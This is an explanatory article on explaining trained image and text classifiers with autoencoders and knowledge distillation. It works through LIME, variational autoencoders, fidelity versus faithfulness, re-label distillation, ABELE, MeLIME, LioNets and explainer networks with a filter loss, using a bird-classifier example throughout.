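# Autoencoders and knowledge distillation for explaining trained neural networks

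## What are post-hoc explanation, autoencoders and knowledge distillation?

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress data and then rebuild it. Knowledge distillation trains one model to imitate another. Since about 2017, researchers have combined the two to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs, although neither was originally meant for explanation.

Suppose a network that names birds from photographs correctly identifies a northern cardinal. The user wants to know which features the answer depended on, such as the red plumage, the crest, or perhaps the garden feeder under the bird. Accuracy alone can't answer this, because if most cardinals in the training pictures sat on feeders, a network that detects feeders would score well too. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately created such a case by training a classifier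 to separate wolves from huskies on 20 pictures, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a network's behaviour produced after training, without changing the network. Well-known methods include LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, and many such methods produce a saliency map, an image that marks how much each pixel or region mattered to a prediction. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, contrasted post-hoc explanation with transparency, meaning that a person can follow the mechanism itself. Post-hoc explanation doesn't reduce accuracy, because the network stays the same. But the explanation may not describe the mechanism, and Lipton warned that people who tune explanations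 to please their audience may end up with plausible but misleading ones. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfect explanation describes only the model and doesn't establish whether the world works the same way. For example, an explanation could show that the bird network relies on crests without showing anything about cardinals themselves.

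Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one input, such as a single photograph, while a global one covers the whole model. The two can disagree without either being wrong. For example, a model might recognise cardinals mainly by colour but rely entirely on the crest in one backlit picture. Local explanations are easier to get, because a function that is very complicated overall may be nearly linear close to one point. However, they generalise poorly to other inputs. Lipton notes that moving a single pixel can produce a very different saliency map.

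### Autoencoders

An autoencoder joins two networks. The encoder E turns an input x, say a bird photograph, into a code, a list of numbers that is usually much shorter than the list of pixel values. The decoder D turns the code back into a picture. Training adjusts both so as to lower a reconstruction loss, commonly the squared distance between the picture and its rebuilt copy:

L(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

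Training an autoencoder takes no human labels, since the input serves as its own target. The code is too short to store every pixel, so the encoder and decoder can lower the loss only by keeping regularities that help rebuild typical training pictures. The loss doesn't require any number in the code to match something a person would name, such as the length of a bird's bill. It also doesn't constrain what the decoder does with codes that no training picture produces, so decoding a random code may give a blurry image.

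The variational autoencoder, or VAE, deals with that last problem. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, replaced the single code with a probability distribution. For each input, the encoder returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every code unit, and the decoder receives a random sample from that distribution:

z = μ + σ ⊙ ε

Here ε is standard normal noise and ⊙ multiplies element by element. Writing the sample this way puts all the randomness in ε, so the training signal can pass back through μ and σ to the encoder. (Kingma and Welling found the obvious alternative estimate of the gradient too noisy for their purposes.) The loss has two terms:

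L(x) = −E[log p(x|z)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The reconstruction term, on the left, is large when the decoder gives the original picture a low probability. If the decoder's distribution is Gaussian with a fixed spread, this comes down to the squared distance again, up to a scale and a constant. The other term is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It compares the encoder's distribution for this input, q(z|x), with a fixed standard normal, p(z), and for a Gaussian code it has a closed form:

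KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²)

A code unit with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to the KL term, but if it has those values for every picture, it carries no information about any of them. A unit with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 locates its picture much more precisely and adds about 3.8. Rebuilding pictures accurately favours sharp, well-separated codes, while the KL term pulls the codes back together around the origin. The relative weight of the two terms is a choice. *Balancing reconstruction error and Kullback-Leibler divergence in Variational Autoencoders* (2020) relates this weight to the variance of the decoder's Gaussian.

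The benefit of this compromise is a code space with fewer holes. If we draw a code from the standard normal distribution, or slightly change the code of a real photograph, the decoder will usually return a picture that resembles the training data.

### Knowledge distillation

In distillation, a trained network acts as the teacher and a new model, the student, trains on the teacher's outputs in place of human labels, or alongside them. The name comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A classifier's last layer computes a raw score, or logit, zᵢ for each class, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

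qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the bird network has three classes and the cardinal picture produces logits of 4, 1 and 0.

| | Cardinal | Summer tanager | Blue jay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability at T = 1 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Probability at T = 4 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

A human label for this picture would be 1 for the cardinal and 0 for every other class. The teacher's probabilities also show that the picture is closer to a tanager (another red bird) than to a jay. The relative probabilities of the wrong classes show how the teacher generalizes. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

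At temperature 1 that pattern hardly affects training, because the probabilities involved are so small. Imagine a student that has the cardinal right but swaps the logits for tanager and jay. Training on the human label alone, it pays no penalty for the swap. With the teacher's probabilities at T = 1 as targets, the swap adds about 0.03 to the loss. At T = 4 it adds about 0.23, once one multiplies by T², as Hinton and colleagues do because the gradients from softened targets shrink in proportion to 1/T². Their full loss is a weighted average:

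L = α · CE(label, student at T = 1) + (1 − α) · T² · CE(teacher at T, student at T)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a mismatch between probabilities. A small α generally worked best for them. After training, the student runs at temperature 1. In the limit of very high temperatures, and with the logits centred on zero, minimising the soft term is equivalent to minimising the squared difference between the two models' logits, which some earlier work had done directly.

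Hinton and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets at temperature 20, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training pictures. The student still misread only 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, and only 14 after they raised one parameter, its bias for the class "3". They chose that correction using test performance, so the last figure somewhat overstates how well the method works. The result is still striking because the student could only have learned about threes from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

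### Copying outputs, copying features

Hinton and colleagues describe a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, whatever parameters implement it. A student can also learn to copy the teacher's intermediate activations. *FitNets* (Romero, Ballas and colleagues, 2014) first trains the lower half of a student to predict the activations of the teacher's middle layer, then distils the outputs as usual. Because the student's layers are narrower, a small regressor r maps the student's features v to the size of the teacher's features u, and the first stage minimizes ½‖u − r(v)‖². On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the student had about 2.5 million parameters and classified 91.61% of test images correctly, while the teacher had about 9 million and classified 90.18% correctly.

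That is an excellent outcome for compression, which was the aim, because the smaller model does the job better. It would be a defect if the student were supposed to *explain* the teacher, since the two must give different answers on at least 1.4% of the images. Compression and explanation also call for different kinds of student. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) uses "distillation" for any transfer from a cumbersome model to a convenient one, where convenient can mean fast or readable. In *Explainable Deep Learning*, Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020) use "model distillation" only when the student is readable, a "white-box" model that mimics the network's input-output behaviour.

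Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018), in *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, distilled an image network into a single decision tree, which serves as a post-hoc, global explanation of the network. They fitted the tree to the network's logits on the training images. It was about 1 to 5% more accurate than an ordinary tree of the same depth, but accuracy against the true labels doesn't measure how closely the tree agrees with the network. A tree is also readable only while it is small, and Lipton points out that a deep one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

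### Fidelity and faithfulness

This agreement, called fidelity, is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's on a stated set of inputs. A simple measure is the share of inputs for which both models rank the same class first. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) used this measure, which never reached 100% in its experiments. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found students whose predictions differed considerably from the teacher's even when they had the capacity to match it perfectly. A student's performance is a poor substitute for measuring fidelity. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between students' performance and their fidelity.

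Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what in the teacher produces its output. A student can have high fidelity without being faithful. If every cardinal in the test pictures sits on a feeder and no other bird does, a student that identifies cardinals by the feeder can agree perfectly with a teacher that identifies them by their crests, but the student is then a wrong account of how the teacher works. Many papers use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" interchangeably, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, so it helps to check what a given paper measured.

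Measuring faithfulness is harder than measuring fidelity. One test, sufficiency, keeps only the part of the input that the explanation picked out and checks that the prediction stays the same. Another, comprehensiveness, deletes that part and checks that the prediction no longer holds. Suppose the bird network can recognize a cardinal from either its plumage or the feeder alone. An explanation that names only the plumage then passes the sufficiency test but fails the comprehensiveness test. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and conclude that anyone choosing a measure must justify it for the intended use. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) had already urged researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because it may be impossible for any explanation to meet a yes-or-no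 standard.

### LIME, a student for one input

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, trains a very simple student near a single input. For the cardinal picture it works like this:

1. Perturb the input. LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and makes many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
2. Query the teacher. Each copy goes through the bird network, which returns a probability for "cardinal".
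3. Fit a weighted linear model. Its inputs are ones and zeros for patches present or absent, its targets are the teacher's probabilities, and copies closer to the original count for more.

The fit minimizes Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where f is the teacher, g is the linear student, z is a perturbed picture and z′ is its list of ones and zeros. The weight π(z) = exp(−d²/s²) falls with the distance d from the original, and the width s controls how fast. A cap on the number of non-zero coefficients keeps the result short enough to read, and the patches with the largest positive coefficients are the explanation.

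Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on classifiers of product reviews that they had trained to use at most ten words for any one review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. This is evidence of faithfulness as well as fidelity, but with a large network we don't have a known set of correct features to check against. In the husky test they showed 27 graduate students ten predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the bad classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

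Some failures come from the method itself. If a network labels sepia photographs "retro", no combination of present and absent patches can express the reason. If the teacher's output curves sharply even close to the input, a linear student will fit badly however many samples are used. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports errors 32% lower on average with a student made of several linear pieces. A picture of a cardinal with grey blocks over its wing is also unlike anything in the training data, so the student may be fitting the teacher's behaviour on pictures that would never occur in use.

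### Combining the tools

An autoencoder can supply the examples from which a student model learns to imitate a trained network, called the teacher. The encoder turns a picture of a cardinal into a code, and the decoder turns slightly shifted versions of that code into similar pictures. Ideally, these show a bird with a shorter crest or duller plumage, rather than one with a hole in it. The teacher labels the new pictures, and a small, readable student is trained to reproduce the labels. The autoencoder itself explains nothing, but its decoder determines which variations the student sees.

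Alternatively, the autoencoder can itself be the student. It then takes the activations h of one of the teacher's hidden layers as input and reconstructs them from a code that people can inspect. Sparse autoencoders, which have many code units but few active at once, do this for language models. The loss is ‖h − D(E(h))‖², the usual reconstruction loss with the teacher's features in place of the image. It closely resembles the loss Romero and colleagues used to match hidden features.

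## How can an autoencoder supply examples for a simple local student?

The bird network never trained on pictures like LIME's greyed-out cardinals, so nothing pushed its outputs on them towards sensible values.

Botari, Hvilshoj and colleagues (2020), in *MeLIME*, tested explanations on a simple problem with a known answer. They placed 10,000 points along a spiral, with x₁ = θ cos θ and x₂ = θ sin θ plus a little noise, and trained a network on 80% of them to predict the length of the spiral up to each point. Its predictions on the remaining points were almost perfect (R² = 0.999). They then explained the network's prediction at the point (0, 8), near the top of a turn. The spiral is almost level there, so x₁ changes about eight times as fast as x₂ along it, and the length grows as x₁ falls. A good explanation should therefore give x₁ most of the weight, with a negative sign. LIME gave high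 importance to x₂ instead. Botari and colleagues traced the error to samples that LIME had drawn away from the spiral, where the network's predictions are meaningless. When they kept the samples close to real data, a linear student put the weight on x₁.

LIME's explanation can help someone understand how the network handles corrupted inputs, because the network does respond to x₂ at points off the spiral. But examples that could pass for bird photographs are more relevant to explaining why the network called a particular photograph a cardinal.

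LIME creates variations of a text by deleting words. Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas (2019) point out in *LioNets* that a six-word sentence has only 2⁶ = 64 such variations, yet LIME draws 5,000 samples from them. Sixty-four are plenty for fitting six weights, but they lack variety because none contains a word that wasn't in the original sentence.

### Perturbing the code

The solution is to change the autoencoder's code for the cardinal picture instead of its pixels, decode the changed codes into new pictures, and fit the student to the teacher's labels for those pictures.

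Wang, Gou and colleagues (2019), in *DeepVID*, used this recipe to diagnose image classifiers visually. A VAE generates neighbours of the image being explained, and knowledge distillation transfers the teacher's behaviour on them to a student small enough for a person to inspect, such as a linear model. They chose a VAE because its neighbours differ from the original in small and meaningful ways, so the teacher's outputs reveal more about how it treats images of that kind. They assessed the method partly through case studies with deep learning experts. Four of the five researchers also described the idea in a patent application for the payments company Visa, *Method, System, and Computer Program Product for Local Approximation* (Gou, Wang and colleagues, 2020). Under its claims, the student can be a linear regression, a decision tree or a set of rules.

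### Re-label distillation

Hua, Ge and Zhang (2021), in *Interpret the Predictions of Deep Networks via Re-Label Distillation*, work with a linear student too, and give enough detail to follow it from photograph to saliency map. They presented the paper at a conference in July 2021, although the preprint dates only from September 2024. Their teachers were ResNet50 and VGG16, two standard networks trained on the ImageNet photographs. For each photograph x, the method goes like this:

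1. Encode x. A VAE trained beforehand returns 500 means μ and 500 standard deviations Σ.
2. Perturb the code. Draw random noise ε and compute z = μ + ε · Σ, element by element. Do this 1,000 times.
3. Decode each z into a synthetic image x′ of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours.
4. Re-label. The teacher classifies every x′. The label y′ is 1 if the class is the same as for the original photograph and 0 if it has changed.
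5. Distil. Train a linear student, with one weight for each colour value of each pixel, on the synthetic images.
6. Lay the student's weights over the photograph as a saliency map.

For the cardinal, a synthetic bird gets a 0 whether the teacher classifies it as a summer tanager or a blue jay, so the student learns the boundary between cardinals and everything else.

Step 2 uses the same formula as VAE training, which causes a problem for step 4. The reconstruction loss in training penalises every decoded sample that differs from the original picture. With noise of the usual size, a very good VAE would return 1,000 near-copies of the same cardinal, the teacher would give them all the same class, and the labels would contain no information. The method therefore needs either a somewhat inaccurate VAE or wider noise. Hua and colleagues write that they wanted meaningful images from different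 categories more than sharp ones. They plot one example in which both labels occur, but don't report how wide the noise is or how often the class changes.

The student's loss adds up two penalties over the synthetic images:

L(w) = Σᵢ [0.7 · ‖P_S(x′ᵢ) − P_T(x′ᵢ)‖₂ + 0.3 · |f_S(x′ᵢ) − y′ᵢ|]

P_T and P_S are the probabilities from the teacher and the student, and f_S is the student's prediction. The first term is the soft loss, as in ordinary distillation, and the second compares the student with the binary label. Since the student has only two classes, P_T is presumably the teacher's probability for the original class versus all the others combined, though the paper doesn't state this explicitly.

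Suppose the teacher gives one synthetic bird a probability of 0.55 for "cardinal", its top class, so the label is 1. If f_S is also a probability and we count both errors as plain differences, the loss for a student output of p is 0.7 · |p − 0.55| + 0.3 · |p − 1|. This is 0.135 at p = 0.55 and 0.315 at p = 1. Raising p from 0.55 by 0.1 adds 0.07 to the first term and subtracts only 0.03 from the second, so the loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher's probability exactly. The labels therefore matter only if the student can't match all the soft targets at once, and a student with this many weights usually can.

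### More weights than examples

For an image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, the student needs 150,528 weights and has 1,000 examples to set them. A student with just two weights, one for a pixel in the cardinal's crest and one for a pixel in its wing, illustrates the problem. In every synthetic image, the two pixels brighten or darken by the same amount. Whenever both pixel values rise by 1, the teacher's score for "cardinal" also rises by 1.

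| Crest weight | Wing weight | Change in score when both pixels rise by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | −4 | 1 |

All four students agree perfectly with the teacher on the synthetic images, but their saliency maps differ. The first highlights the crest, the second highlights the wing and the third highlights both equally. In the fourth, a bright wing is evidence *against* a cardinal. The teacher may use only the crest, but we can't determine this from synthetic images of this kind.

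The same thing happens at full size. The synthetic images form a matrix X with 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, and a student with weights w gives them the scores Xw. If Xv = 0, then X(w + v) = Xw, so students with weights w and w + v give the same scores, and high fidelity on the synthetic images can't help choose between them. Because X has at most 1,000 independent rows, the vectors v that satisfy Xv = 0 form a space of at least 149,528 dimensions.

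Making more images helps less than one might expect, because every image comes from a code of only 500 numbers. For small perturbations the decoder D is roughly linear:

x′ ≈ D(μ) + J(z − μ)

J is a matrix with 150,528 rows and 500 columns, so under this approximation the images vary in at most 500 directions. Even a million images would leave about 150,000 directions undetermined. A real decoder is curved, so the images also vary in other directions, but only very slightly when the perturbations are small.

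The loss contains no penalty on the weights themselves, so the training procedure determines which student we get. For a linear student, each step of plain gradient descent adds a weighted sum of the training images to w. If training starts with all weights at zero, the final saliency map is a weighted sum of the 1,000 synthetic images. Most of these images show a similar bird in a similar position, so the map can look like a bird regardless of which part of the bird the teacher relies on. If training starts from random weights, their components along the undetermined directions remain in the map as noise. Hua and colleagues don't specify the starting weights or the training algorithm.

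Their maps beat LIME's on tests that delete or insert the highlighted pixels, which is evidence that the teacher's output depends on those pixels. But another student that fits the synthetic images equally well might produce a different map that scores as well or better.

A penalty on the weights makes the choice explicit. Ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, picks the third row of the table, which splits the credit evenly. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights rules out the fourth row but does not distinguish between the first three. When pixels are similar but not identical, this second penalty tends to keep a few of them and set the weights of the rest to zero. Both penalties are assumptions about what an explanation should look like, and neither depends on how the teacher works.

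Grouping neighbouring pixels into patches called superpixels, as LIME does, reduces the number of weights. Cutting the image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. If the student's input for each patch is the change in its average brightness from the original, the student has 196 weights to set with 1,000 examples, which is enough as long as the patches vary separately. If the decoder always reddens the crest and the wing together, the student again cannot separate their effects. LIME's unnatural pictures have an advantage here, because LIME can grey out the feeder and leave the bird unchanged, even if the two always appeared together in the training data. Replacing pixels with concepts that people have labelled also reduces the number of weights. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) includes a linear student of this type, called ELUDE, among its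 distillation methods.

Alternatively, the student can take the code as its input. It then needs 500 weights for 1,000 examples, and because the noise is independent for each code unit, no two inputs always move together. The examples now determine the weights, but the weights are harder to interpret. For example, we can't tell what a weight of 0.8 on code unit 212 means for a picture of a cardinal. To see what the weights represent, we can start from the original code, take small steps in the direction they give, and decode each step into a picture. The pictures show how the bird changes as the teacher's score rises or falls, but not which of those changes the teacher responds to.

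### A decision tree on the code

In *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (2020), Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues present ABELE, a method that trains the student on the codes but shows the user only pictures. The codes have only 4 numbers for handwritten digits (MNIST), 8 for small pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST) and 16 for the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Guidotti and colleagues kept them short to avoid the problems of high dimensions.

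The codes come from an adversarial autoencoder. Like a VAE, it keeps the codes close to a chosen distribution, but it uses a third network, the discriminator, instead of the KL term. The discriminator learns to distinguish the encoder's codes from codes drawn at random from the chosen distribution, while the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. After training, ABELE also uses the discriminator to filter the new codes it generates. The discriminator rates how valid each code is, and by default ABELE discards any rated below 0.5.

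To explain why a classifier (the teacher) labelled an image of a digit as a nine, ABELE first encodes the image and generates a neighbourhood of codes. In the experiments, a genetic algorithm generated these by repeatedly varying codes and keeping those that scored best on a specified measure. ABELE decodes the valid codes into pictures, uses the teacher to label them, and fits a decision tree (the student) that predicts the label from the code. The neighbourhood must include both codes whose pictures the teacher labels as nines and codes whose pictures it labels as something else, so that the student has examples of both.

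The path through the tree for the original image gives a rule, such as "if the second code number is above 0.4 and the third is below 1.1, the digit is a nine." ABELE also looks for paths that end in a different class and break as few of the rule's conditions as possible. These give counterfactual rules, such as "if the second number drops below 0.4, the digit becomes a four." The rules would mean little to a user, so ABELE draws new codes that satisfy each one and decodes them into pictures. The pictures are called exemplars if they stay in the original class and counterexemplars if they leave it.

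For one image of a nine, the exemplars included a digit very close to a four, which the teacher still classified as a nine because the top of the loop was closed. When the loop had a gap, the teacher classified the digit as a four. For a boot, the counterexemplars suggested that the teacher classifies a boot with a poorly defined neck as a sneaker. Moving gradually from the original image's code to a counterexemplar's code also produces a series of pictures that shows the class changing.

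ABELE also produces a saliency map, but unlike LIME's, it shows how far a picture can vary within its class. For every pixel, ABELE subtracts each exemplar from the original and takes the median of the differences. Where the median is near zero, the exemplars share that part of the original, and Guidotti and colleagues read it as a part that must stay the same. On the nine, the leg was such a part, while the loop could be more compact. However, a pixel that the decoder never changes will look essential even if the teacher ignores it.

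Guidotti and colleagues compared the fidelity of ABELE's tree with that of LIME's linear student. When the teacher was a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), ABELE did better on all three datasets. When it was a neural network, LIME's average was slightly higher, but its results varied much more from image to image. The scores aren't directly comparable, because each student has to match the teacher on its own method's neighbourhood, which contains decoded digits for ABELE and partly hidden ones for LIME. ABELE's maps were also much steadier than LIME's. After adding noise to the digits, the researchers measured the largest change in the map relative to the change in the image, and found 0.38 for ABELE and 1.49 for LIME. A plain gradient map scored 0.39, though, so a stable map doesn't require an autoencoder.

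They did not run an experiment with human users. Instead, they gave a few exemplars and counterexemplars to a classifier that assigns each new image the class of its nearest example. With one to four of these examples, the classifier did better than with real images chosen by two standard selection methods. With more examples, one of those methods gave better results. This experiment tests whether the pictures represent their classes well, not whether they help a person understand the teacher.

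*Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2021) and *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling* (2023) later applied ABELE to skin lesion classifiers. A doctor could compare a patient's lesion with synthetic lesions that the classifier puts in the same or a different class. *Explainable AI in Time-Sensitive Scenarios* (2025) describes a successor to ABELE, a "prefetched offline" explanation model for uses in which explanations have to arrive quickly.

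### Choosing the neighbourhood

For Botari and colleagues, the VAE is only one of several possible generators. Their method, MeLIME, lets the user pick one to suit the data:

- For tables with few columns, it picks real data points near the input and samples around them. They used this one for the spiral.
- For tables with more columns, it first compresses the data with principal component analysis, a linear method, and then does the same.
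- For images it uses a VAE, and adds noise drawn evenly between −r and r to every number in the code.
- For text it replaces one word at a time with a word that occurs in similar contexts.

The setting r makes the size of the neighbourhood an explicit choice. In re-label distillation, the encoder's standard deviations set the neighbourhood's relative width for each code unit. They reflect how precisely the VAE locates the image in code space, not how quickly the teacher's output changes around it.

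The student can be a linear model, a regression tree or a set of simple statistics. Botari and colleagues used both LIME and MeLIME to explain a single prediction by a random forest that sorted iris flowers into three species. LIME's student differed from the forest by about 0.12, and MeLIME's by at most 0.04. In another test, a simple word-based classifier gave a film review a 0.71 probability of being positive. Replacing "refreshing" with "dull" lowered this to 0.47, which seems reasonable. But changing "the masses" to "wonderful masses" raised it to 0.82, and the new phrase makes no sense. Botari and colleagues take the high score as a reason to trust the classifier less. It is equally a sign that a generator meant to stay close to real data can still produce unrealistic text.

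MeLIME also has a rule for how many examples to generate. It adds them in batches, refits the student after each one, and stops when the student's error has settled and its coefficients have stopped changing:

δ = (1/d) Σⱼ |αⱼ(new) − αⱼ(old)|

α is the list of d coefficients, and δ must fall below a limit that the user sets. This protects against explanations that would change with another random sample, but it doesn't resolve the problem of too many weights. In the crest and wing example, ridge regression returns equal weights however many images we add, so δ goes to zero even though the first and second students still fit just as well.

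LioNets, the method of Mollas and colleagues, uses the teacher's own penultimate layer, the last one before the output, as the code. Mollas and colleagues copied the trained network, removed its final layer, froze the rest and trained a decoder to rebuild the input from the output of the remaining layers. The teacher thus serves as the encoder, and small changes to the code are changes in the features from which the teacher computes its output. By contrast, a VAE trained on photographs compresses whatever varies among them, including things that make no difference to the teacher. LioNets works only on neural networks whose internal layers are accessible, whereas ABELE only needs to query the teacher.

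LioNets tested this method on two sets of short texts, one of hateful and harmless YouTube comments and one of spam and ordinary phone messages. The network received each text as a list of word weights. To make neighbours, LioNets multiplied one number in the code at a time by 0, ¼, ½, 2 or 4, decoded the results into word weights, and passed these through the full network to get probabilities. The student was a ridge regression.

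The evidence that this improves on LIME is thin. In one harmless comment, the two methods disagreed about whether the word "are" raised or lowered the network's probability of hate. Removing the word lowered that probability from 0.00208 to 0.00197, which agrees with LioNets. The spam example is similar. Removing "wife" lowered the probability from 0.00014 to 0.000095. These tests cover only one word in each of two texts, and the network had classified both texts with near certainty.

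Mollas and colleagues also measured how far the neighbours lay from the original YouTube comment. In the code space, the average distance was 0.94 for LIME's neighbours and 0.22 for those of LioNets. But the LioNets figure describes the codes before decoding. The network computes its probabilities from the decoded word weights, and passing these back through the network may give quite different codes. The decoded weights lay 0.76 from the original comment, compared with 0.40 for LIME's. In their extended version of *LioNets* (Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas, 2021), they wrote that the first procedure had produced a strange distribution of neighbours in both spaces, and they replaced it.

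They found the decoder the hardest part to train because the encoder was frozen. A classifier's penultimate layer only has to retain information that helps distinguish the classes. If the bird network has discarded the background by that layer, the decoder cannot recover the feeder in a particular photograph from the code and has to fill in something typical of the training data.

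## How can an explainer network rewrite hidden features as object parts?

An explainer network translates a trained network's hidden features into features that are easier to interpret, such as one that responds to crests and another that responds to wings. LioNets instead decodes the hidden features back into an input.

The method was designed for convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard image classifiers of the 2010s. A convolutional layer consists of filters, often several hundred. Each filter slides across the layer's input and produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responded at each location. Near the output, one filter may respond to unrelated things, such as a cat's head and its legs. Conversely, a network usually represents one part with several filters together, as Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) point out in *Interpretable Compositional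 Convolutional Neural Networks*. We therefore can't expect to understand the layer by labeling its filters one at a time.

In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) added a penalty during training, the filter loss, that pushes each filter to respond to one part of one kind of object. They called the result an interpretable CNN. The change lowered VGG-16's accuracy at telling birds from other images from 98.91% to 96.51%, but raised its accuracy at telling six animals apart from 89.71% to 91.60%. The method produces a new network, so it can't explain one that is already in use.

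*Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) therefore moves the filter loss into a separate student, called the explainer, and leaves the teacher, called the performer, unchanged.

### Two tracks and a decoder

The student takes its input from just below the teacher's top convolutional layer. Its encoder has two parallel tracks:

- The interpretable track has two convolutional layers, whose filters are subject to the filter loss. After each layer come a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and a mask.
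- The ordinary track has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a pooling layer that shrinks the maps. It has no filter loss, so it can carry textures and anything else that doesn't fit into parts.

The mask is centered on the strongest cell in a feature map and sets everything far from it to zero. On a 14 × 14 map, it keeps at most 25 of the 196 cells and gives them weights that decrease with distance from the strongest cell. If a filter responds strongly to a cardinal's crest and weakly to its tail, the mask removes the response to the tail.

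The encoder then mixes the two tracks:

x_enc = p · x_interp + (1 − p) · x_ordin

The student learns a single mixing weight p, between 0 and 1, for all images. Before mixing, it divides each feature map by that map's average strength across the training images. Otherwise, the interpretable track could have a high p and still contribute little because its values were small.

The decoder has two fully connected layers, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. They rebuild the features of fc6 and fc7, the teacher's own fully connected layers just before the class scores. This is an autoencoder in a loose sense, since the decoder's target is what the teacher computes from the encoder's input rather than the input itself. The rebuilt fc7 features have the same size as the originals, so one can check them by putting them in the originals' place and letting the rest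 of the teacher classify the picture.

### The three-part loss

The student minimizes

L = Σₗ λₗ · ‖xₗ − xₗ*‖² − η · log p + Σ_f λ_f · Loss_f

Here xₗ is a rebuilt layer and xₗ* is the teacher's version of it. The first sum, over fc6 and fc7, is the usual reconstruction loss. Loss_f is the filter loss for filter f, and λₗ, λ_f and η are weights.

The term −log p favours the interpretable track, falling from 0.69 at p = 0.5 to 0.04 at p = 0.96. Reconstruction usually pushes p lower, because the decoder needs some texture information to rebuild the teacher's features. The final p therefore depends partly on η, which Zhang and colleagues set to 1,000,000 for three of their teachers and 150,000 for VGG-16.

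### The filter loss on a 3 × 3 map

The filter loss compares each feature map with a set of templates. For a map of n × n cells there are n² templates for a part at each possible location, plus one for pictures in which the part is absent. In the template for a given location, a cell d steps away (horizontal plus vertical) has the value

t = τ · max(1 − 4d/n, −1)

where τ is a small positive constant. In the template for an absent part, every cell is −τ. A 3 × 3 map thus has ten templates, three of which look like this in units of τ:

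| Row | Part in the centre | Part at top left | Part absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | −1, −⅓, −1 | 1, −⅓, −1 | −1, −1, −1 |
| Middle | −⅓, 1, −⅓ | −⅓, −1, −1 | −1, −1, −1 |
| Bottom | −1, −⅓, −1 | −1, −1, −1 | −1, −1, −1 |

A map's score against a template is the sum of their cell-by-cell products. If a filter responds to a cardinal with a 6 in the centre cell and zeros elsewhere, its map scores 6 on the centre template and −2 or −6 on all the others. If the filter instead responds with a 3 at top left, where the crest is, and a 3 at bottom right, where the tail is, the total response is the same, but the best score on any template is 3 − 3 = 0.

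The scores become probabilities by comparison with other pictures:

p(x|T) = exp(score of x on T) / Z_T

Z_T is the sum of exp(score) over the maps from all training pictures. A blank map scores 0 on every template. On the template for an absent part, any response makes the score negative, so blank maps fit that template best.

The filter loss is the negative of the mutual information between maps and templates, a measure of how much knowing one tells us about the other:

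Loss_f = −Σ_T p(T) Σₓ p(x|T) · log[p(x|T) / p(x)]

Every template has the same prior probability, p(T) = 1/(n² + 1), or one in ten here. Zhang and colleagues show that minimizing this loss reduces the uncertainty, given the map, about whether the picture shows the filter's category and, if it does, where the filter's part is.

Computing the exact gradient is slow, so Zhang and colleagues use an approximation that assigns each filter to the category whose pictures activate it most. For a picture from that category, training pushes the filter's map towards the template centred on the map's strongest cell. For any other picture, it pushes the map towards the template for an absent part. Zhang and colleagues describe the training as needing no labels for pictures or parts, but this step requires knowing each picture's category.

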